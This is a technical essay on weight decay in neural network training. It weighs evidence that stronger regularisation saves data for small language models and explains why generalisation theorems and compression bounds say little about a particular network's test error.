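The figure of 10 compares a complete recipe, including the ensemble, with a reference recipe called nanochat, so it does not mean that regularisation alone saves 90% of the data. Kim and colleagues' factor of about 2 is a better estimate of what stronger weight decay contributes, because their standard recipe had a tuned learning rate and number of passes.

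### Is the saving due to the penalty?

The experiments on repeated text suggest that weight decay can be a useful regulariser, in the broad sense of anything that reduces overfitting, contrary to the claim that it never is. Lovelace and colleagues tried four weight decay strengths from 0.1 to 3.0, and the overfitting coefficient fell with every increase. The Kempner Institute's *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* also reports that larger weight decay narrows the gap between training and validation loss.

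But D'Angelo and colleagues dispute how weight decay reduces test error when training makes many passes, not whether it does. The later measurements of loss don't settle this. Testing the mechanism would require training on repeated text without weight decay while reproducing its effects on the learning rate and the gradient noise. If overfitting returned, the shrinking of the weights would be responsible. D'Angelo and colleagues ran a version of this test that reproduced the effect on the learning rate, but they ran it for a single pass, where there was no overfitting to prevent.

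The single-pass results from D'Angelo and colleagues agree well with the newer work. A little weight decay can help optimisation, but Lovelace and colleagues found that a lot of it is harmful when the training text is not repeated. The disagreement is therefore mainly about scarce data, which D'Angelo and colleagues studied only with images.

Weight decay was also not equivalent to a squared-norm penalty in the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, because both groups used the AdamW optimiser. AdamW rescales the gradient of the loss separately for each weight but shrinks all weights at the same rate.

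Stronger regularisation saves more data than early stopping alone. Kim and colleagues tuned the number of passes in the standard recipe so that training could stop before overfitting became severe, but it still needed about twice as much text as the more strongly regularised recipe. Early stopping closely matched the penalty in the ridge example, but this doesn't seem to hold for large networks trained on little text.

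The standard recipe already had a weight decay of 0.1, so the experiment measures the benefit of a stronger penalty over a weak one, not of a penalty over none. It also doesn't show whether some other method without a penalty, such as a different learning-rate schedule, could save as much data. Ensembling and self-distillation might achieve part of the saving. In self-distillation, a new model trains on the original text and on text generated by an earlier model of the same size. With this method, Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model matched the estimated loss of an infinitely large regularised model. But the earlier model had strong weight decay, so this didn't test training without a penalty either.

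### How far the figures extend

All these models are small by current standards. Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, as did Xu and colleagues, while Baron and colleagues' main experiments stopped at about 400 million. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion tokens, far less text than the largest models are trained on. Developers with more text per parameter would make fewer passes over it, which reduces the benefit of strong weight decay.

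Extrapolating to their scale depends on which curve is fitted. Kim and colleagues' curves level off at a loss of about 1.9, while Xu and colleagues' curve for an infinitely large regularised model levels off at 0.31, with an exponent of 0.125. Differences in set-up affect the losses, but a gap this wide suggests that neither experiment reliably establishes the lowest loss achievable in the long run. The claim that regularisation continues to reduce the data needed by a constant factor relies on such fits.

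Finding the right settings also takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues searched separately for the best number of passes, learning rate and weight decay for each combination of model size and text. Baron and colleagues' rule reduces the searching needed. They tested it on a run that used 16 times as much computation as the runs used to fit it. The settings it predicted were close to the best, but the model had only 398 million parameters.

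Finally, all the main multiples are based on validation loss, which only partly predicts performance on other tasks. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, validation loss and task performance improved together, and the best ensemble outperformed the best weakly regularised model by 9% on average over three question-answering benchmarks. The evidence for the hidden-token objective is weaker. Its largest gain was from 45% to 55% accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%.

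The data efficiency also varies with the task. For Mandal and colleagues' ensemble, it was about 10 times when measured by validation loss, 7.9 times by accuracy on one set of science questions, and 13.4 times by accuracy on another. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, extending their own method from 256 to 960 passes lowered the data efficiency from 17.0 to 14.7 times, even though the validation loss improved. The underlying accuracies differ by only half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error.

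## Why do these theorems bound learnability rather than test error?

Most of the theorems so far describe how many examples a method needs across a whole family of distributions, or how fast that number grows with the number of inputs. They don't give the test error of a particular trained network, which is usually what the person who trained it wants to know, or show whether weight decay lowered that error. The exceptions are exact formulas for linear regression and some recent approximate theories of small networks.

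### Who chooses the distribution

| Kind of result | What is fixed, and in what order |
|---|---|
| Learnability | One learner and one sample size work for every distribution in a family |
| Separation | For each number of inputs d, some distribution makes one method succeed and its rival fail |
| Test error | The trained model, the distribution and the sample size n are all given |

In a learnability theorem, the sample size is fixed before the distribution is chosen, so it must be large enough for the worst distribution. To prove a separation, a theorist takes a particular rival method and looks for a distribution on which it fails. A user's distribution may be much easier than the worst case, and the rival method may do well on it.

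Suppose a class contains only two models, a perfect one and a wrong one, which disagree on a share p of inputs. The learner returns the wrong model whenever both fit the sample, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n after n examples, so the expected error is p(1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, the error is 3.5% after 10 examples and about 0.0003% after 100. For any fixed p, the error falls exponentially with n. But the worst p for a given n is 1/(n + 1), which gives an error of about 0.37/n. After 100 examples, the worst-case error is 0.37%, more than 1,000 times the error at p = 0.1.

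*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes the classical guarantee as the upper envelope of all the learning curves. No single distribution's learning curve has to follow that envelope, because the worst distribution can change with the sample size n. Burla and Livni's problems also change with n, because the number of parameters grows with the sample.

Bousquet and colleagues instead fix the distribution and let n grow. They prove that for any class of models, the best achievable error falls either exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the theory to problems where no model in the class is perfect. These rates are closer to what a user sees, but their constants depend on the distribution. If p is 0.001 in the two-model example, the error after 100 examples is still 90% of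 its initial value, even though it falls exponentially.

### The weight-decay theorem with 100 inputs

Wei and colleagues proved that the penalised network has an error rate of at most order √(d/n), and that the kernel method fails when n is below a small constant times d². The theorem does not specify its constants, so suppose they all equal one, with 100 inputs and a target error of 5%.

The bound √(100/n) falls to 0.05 at n = 40,000. The kernel provably fails only up to n = 100² = 10,000, where the bound on the network's error is still 0.1. Between 10,000 and 40,000 examples, the theorem guarantees neither that the network meets the target nor that the kernel fails. So with 100 inputs, it doesn't establish a gap at any sample size.

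The network's guarantee requires 400d examples, while the kernel fails with up to d² examples, so a gap appears only when d exceeds 400. More realistic constants make this threshold much higher. The margin of 1/8 multiplies the error bound by 8/√2, or about 5.7, which multiplies the number of examples required by 32. This factor of 32 applies only as the penalty tends to zero. Wei and colleagues' theorem uses a positive λ and guarantees only a tenth of the best margin, which multiplies the number of examples by another 100.

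| Constants in the network's bound | Examples for 5% error when d = 100 | A gap appears when d exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All set to one | 40,000 | 400 |
| Margin of 1/8, λ tending to zero | 1.28 million | 12,800 |
| Margin of 1/80, positive λ | 128 million | 1.28 million |

The table still equates the kernel's failure with an error above 5%, although the proven minimum is only about 7 in a million. To prove the gap fully, the network's error would have to be below that minimum, which takes about 20 billion times d examples even with the other constants set to one. The number of inputs would then have to exceed 20 billion.

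This doesn't mean that the network needs so many examples. The sharper margin bound that Telgarsky used gives an error of order d/n, up to logarithms, for a network with the same margin. With constants set to one, that bound guarantees 5% error with 2,000 examples instead of 40,000, and the threshold for d falls from 400 to 20. The network and its training are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the proof.

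The theorem shows how the number of examples needed grows with the number of inputs. Doubling the inputs doubles the number of examples sufficient for the network and quadruples the number below which the kernel provably fails.

### The network in the theorem and the network in use

Wei and colleagues' bound applies to the global minimum of the penalised loss, which ordinary training may not reach. It also requires a particular penalty strength. For a two-layer network with two labels, their formula is

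λ = γ*/(e·n^c),

where γ* is the largest possible normalised margin, e is about 2.718, and c is a sufficiently large constant that they don't specify. If c were 2, then with γ* = 1/8 and n = 10,000, λ would be about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. At a learning rate of 0.1, a penalty this weak would take about 7.5 billion steps to halve a weight that the data didn't affect. In their own simulation, Wei and colleagues used a λ about a million times larger.

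A user can avoid both problems by measuring the trained network's normalised margin and putting it into the margin bound, which holds for any network. But the resulting bound may be too loose to be useful. With 100 inputs and 40,000 examples, the bound on the error is 28% for a margin of 1/8 and 281% for a margin of 1/80, even if the omitted constant is one.

### Bounds that rise as the error falls

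Most bounds of this kind add a measure of complexity to the training loss. The proofs usually rely on uniform convergence, which means the training loss is close to the population risk for every model in some class at once. If the trained model belongs to the class, its test error can't be much higher than its training error.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how such bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained a fully connected depth-5 network on handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example, and stopped once it classified 99% of the training set correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error would fall by a factor of about 3.3, while the bounds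 would rise by a factor of at least 6.6.

The bounds grew because they depend on the size of the weights. The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The product of the layers' spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input, grew in proportion to n. The bounds improved when each update used a larger batch of examples.

Weight decay directly shrinks the weights, so it can lower a bound that depends on their size without lowering the test error. A smaller bound is therefore weak evidence that the penalty helped. However, Nagarajan and Kolter studied training without an explicit penalty in both their experiments and their theorems, and they note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay.

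### A classifier that fails on a typical sample

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that uniform convergence can fail however carefully one applies it. In their example, the learner is a linear classifier trained for one step. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and many noise coordinates. With 100 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the scores work out as follows:

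1. On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the score in favour of the correct label. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the classifier is almost always right.
2. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 in favour of the correct label, because training added that example's own noise to the weights. The total is about 36.
3. If someone reverses the sign of the noise in every training example, the noise adds about −32 instead. The total is −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

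The reversed sample is as likely as the original. A two-sided uniform convergence bound must be at least as large as the gap between the population error and the error on typical samples, for every classifier that training might return. Here, one such classifier has almost no test error but 100% error on the reversed sample, so the bound is close to 1. Restricting the class to the classifiers that training actually produces doesn't help, even though all of them have low test error.

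Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. The network's test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the trained network misclassified all of the moved points.

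Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that this argument is limited because its example shows a good model doing badly on an unlucky sample. Guaranteeing low test error only requires a one-sided bound, which shows that bad models rarely do well on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that the one-sided bounds in use, including the PAC-Bayes bounds discussed below, are no better in their example. Whether a purely one-sided method could work remains open.

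### What the fitted model doesn't reveal

Bartlett and Long proved a different limit on bounds computed only from the fitted model, the number of examples and the required confidence. The limit applies however the bound is proved. They study linear regression with noisy labels and more input variables than examples, where the learner returns the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly.

Their proof compares two cases. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution, so a new input is never the same as a training input. Fitting the noise then does little harm, and the excess risk falls as 1/√n. In the second, inputs come from a finite list whose length is proportional to n. A new input often repeats a training input, and the model predicts that input's noisy label, so the excess risk stays above a constant.

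Bartlett and Long arrange the label noise and the number of distinct examples so that the fitted models have the same distribution in both situations. A bound valid in the second situation must therefore be too high in the first. For most sample sizes, the bound exceeds a constant with probability at least one half, even though the true excess risk tends to zero. The theorem assumes that the bound holds for a broad range of distributions and doesn't get much worse as data are added.

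Exact risk formulas avoid this problem by using the variance of the inputs along each direction. But Bartlett and Long note that the training data estimate the small variances poorly when an exact fit to noisy data is harmless.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a similar limit for classification in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, where the bounds may also use the training set. If the number of examples is at most half the VC dimension of the class, every such estimate of the population error is off by at least about 1/8 for many combinations of algorithm and distribution (at least 49% of them, according to their summary).

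A simple case shows how an estimate of a model's test error can be off by 1/8. Suppose there are 2n equally likely inputs, and the class can label them in every possible way. The training set contains at most n of them, and the returned model fits all the training labels. If the model also labels every other input correctly, its error is zero. If the true labels of the other inputs were instead chosen by coin flips, its expected error is at least 1/4. The training set and the model can be identical in the two cases, so any single estimate is off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

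Knowing the training algorithm can make population error easier to estimate. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same model has a population error close to its training error. But Gastpar and colleagues also prove that, for an algorithm that learns a suitable set of parities, no estimate is always within 1/4 of the population error, even if it is designed for that algorithm. Accurate bounds for overparameterised models therefore require assumptions about the distribution as well. They recommend studying specific combinations of algorithm and distribution, though they acknowledge that other researchers interpret their results differently.

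Despite these limits, one can still measure the error on held-out data, but Gastpar and colleagues remark that doing so gives little insight into why the model generalises.

### Certificates from compression

Some bounds computed from training data do give useful numbers for large networks. They assign each possible model h a prior weight P(h) before looking at the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The bound for finite classes allows each model the same share of the failure probability δ. If h gets the share P(h)δ instead, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h at once,

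L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound is tighter for a model that was likely under the prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes this as the benefit of a preference that agrees with the data. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single model to a random choice among models.

A natural choice is P(h) = 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits in a compressed file that describes the model. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this approach through a series of papers that shortened the file by training fewer parameters or storing each weight less precisely. Suppose a network has 100,000 parameters of 32 bits each and 60,000 training examples. Uncompressed, the file is 3.2 million bits and the square root is about 4.3, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the network compresses to 1,000 bits, the square root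 is 0.076, so with 95% confidence the population error is at most 7.6 percentage points above the training error.

The term log(1/P(h)) acts much like a penalty, since choosing the model with the lowest bound means balancing training loss against description length. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues on this basis that a learner doesn't need a small class of models. A very flexible class can generalise if training includes a preference for some models over others, which the paper calls a soft inductive bias. A penalty is one way to create this preference, but the bound holds wherever the preference comes from.

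Researchers have applied these bounds to steadily larger models. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first meaningful bound in 2017, for a three-layer network with randomised weights trained on handwritten digits. Researchers later used compression to obtain bounds for image networks trained on more than a million photographs. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that the first such bounds for large language models came in 2024 and relied on extreme compression.

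*Requential Coding* (2026) improves on bounds obtained by storing each weight in about four bits. For models of different sizes trained for one pass over 2 billion tokens, its bounds fell as the models grew, as did the true test loss. The four-bit method was competitive only for small models trained for unusually long, even under the generous assumption that rounding the weights doesn't reduce accuracy. A compression bound can therefore track actual differences in test loss, unlike the bounds in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment.

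These results are consistent with the earlier limits because Gastpar and colleagues rule out only bounds that are tight everywhere. A bound can still be tight on data that suit the prior and loose on other data. It can also be non-vacuous without being tight, since it only has to guarantee a lower error rate than random guessing. With ten equally common labels, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a guarantee of at most 85% errors would count.

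The bound also usually applies to the compressed model and not necessarily to the original, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out. In *Requential Coding*, the bounds apply to student models distilled from other models, while the test losses come from models trained in the normal way. If the original and compressed models disagree on at most 2% of new inputs, the original's error rate is at most 2 percentage points higher than the compressed model's, but estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs.

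This distinction matters for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, which has a low test error that no uniform convergence bound can certify. Setting its noise weights to zero leaves a model with few parameters, an equally low test error and a good bound.

A compression bound is an upper bound on the error of one model after training. If one network is trained with weight decay and another without it, the network with the lower bound might still have the higher test error.

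### Predicting the error itself

The formulas for ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent are more informative than upper bounds because they closely approximate the actual errors, so we can validly use them to compare the two methods. But calculating them requires knowing the variances of the inputs, the noise level and the strength of the signal.

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) predicts error curves for two-layer networks trained with weight decay and added noise. After long enough training, the network's weights are a random draw from a known distribution, in which small weights that fit the data well are the most likely. This distribution is too complicated to calculate directly because every hidden unit affects every other. The paper replaces the effect of the other units on each unit with an average, then solves for an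 average that matches the one the units produce under it.

They tested the theory on a network with 512 hidden units, where the target was the product of four of the 35 inputs. The theory correctly predicts that the network learns almost nothing below a critical number of examples and then improves suddenly, but it greatly underestimates the improvement. In the trained network, only 9 units became strongly aligned with the target, and their weights on the four relevant inputs grew much larger than the rest. Averaging over the units removes most of this effect.

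Göring and colleagues restored it by giving each input its own penalty strength, which adapts to the data. Large weights on an input weaken its penalty, so those weights can grow further. The revised theory closely matches the measured test error over a range of sample sizes and noise levels.

It also reproduces the finding that moderate noise lowered the critical number of examples, with a turning point at a noise strength of about 0.05. Much stronger noise prevented learning. Göring and colleagues used a training rule in which weight decay increases in proportion to the noise variance, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of noise from that of weight decay. The theory covers only two-layer networks, and they expect it to suit sparse targets best.

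Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, aim only to predict how the necessary number of examples grows. They start with random networks whose weights follow the distribution implied by weight decay. Let q be the tiny probability that such a network already resembles the target, and v the average squared error of these random networks on the training set. Fitting n examples can raise this probability by at most a factor of e^(nv/(2κ)), where κ is the strength of the penalty. For training to succeed, n therefore has to be at least about

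(2κ/v) log(1/q).

If 2κ/v is 1 and q is e^(−1000), the network needs about 1,000 examples.

To estimate q, Rubin and colleagues compare the ways a random network could come to resemble the target. For a three-layer network learning a cubic function of one hidden projection of d inputs, the estimated requirement is on the order of d³ examples if the features stay random. It falls to order d if some units specialise in the hidden projection and the layer widths grow in proportion to d. With 100 inputs and 100 units per layer, that is a drop from a million examples to 100, ignoring constants and the factor of κ. In their experiments, the learning curves for different d nearly coincided once they divided the number of examples by d.

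They also predicted that a layer of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, needs a number of examples proportional to the square root of its input length, and experiments agreed with this too. But the estimates rest on heuristic arguments, leave out constants and don't give the test error. They also can't show how many fewer examples are needed with a penalty, because the lower bound tends to zero as κ does, which makes it useless for training without a penalty.

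### What a theorem about a particular model would need

Proving that weight decay reduces the number of examples a particular network needs would require an upper bound below the target error for the network with the penalty and a lower bound above it for the same network without the penalty. Both bounds would have to hold at the same sample size and have explicit constants. For a target error of 5% in Wei and colleagues' problem with 100 inputs, it would be enough to prove that, with 5,000 examples, the error is at most 4% with weight decay and at least 6% without it.

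Both bounds would have to describe the weights that training reaches at the λ, learning rate and initial scale in use. The unpenalised version would also need a well-chosen initial scale and stopping time, since these can have a similar effect to a penalty. The user would also have to be able to check the assumptions about the distribution, because a correct theorem might not apply to the data at hand.

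For linear regression with known input variances, the existing formulas nearly meet these conditions. For small networks, Göring and colleagues' theory predicts the curve for penalised training, but one would also need an equally accurate curve for training without weight decay or noise. For large networks, the practical alternative is to train both versions on several amounts of data and compare their errors on held-out examples. Kim and colleagues did this with weak and strong weight decay, and the same design would work with no weight decay.
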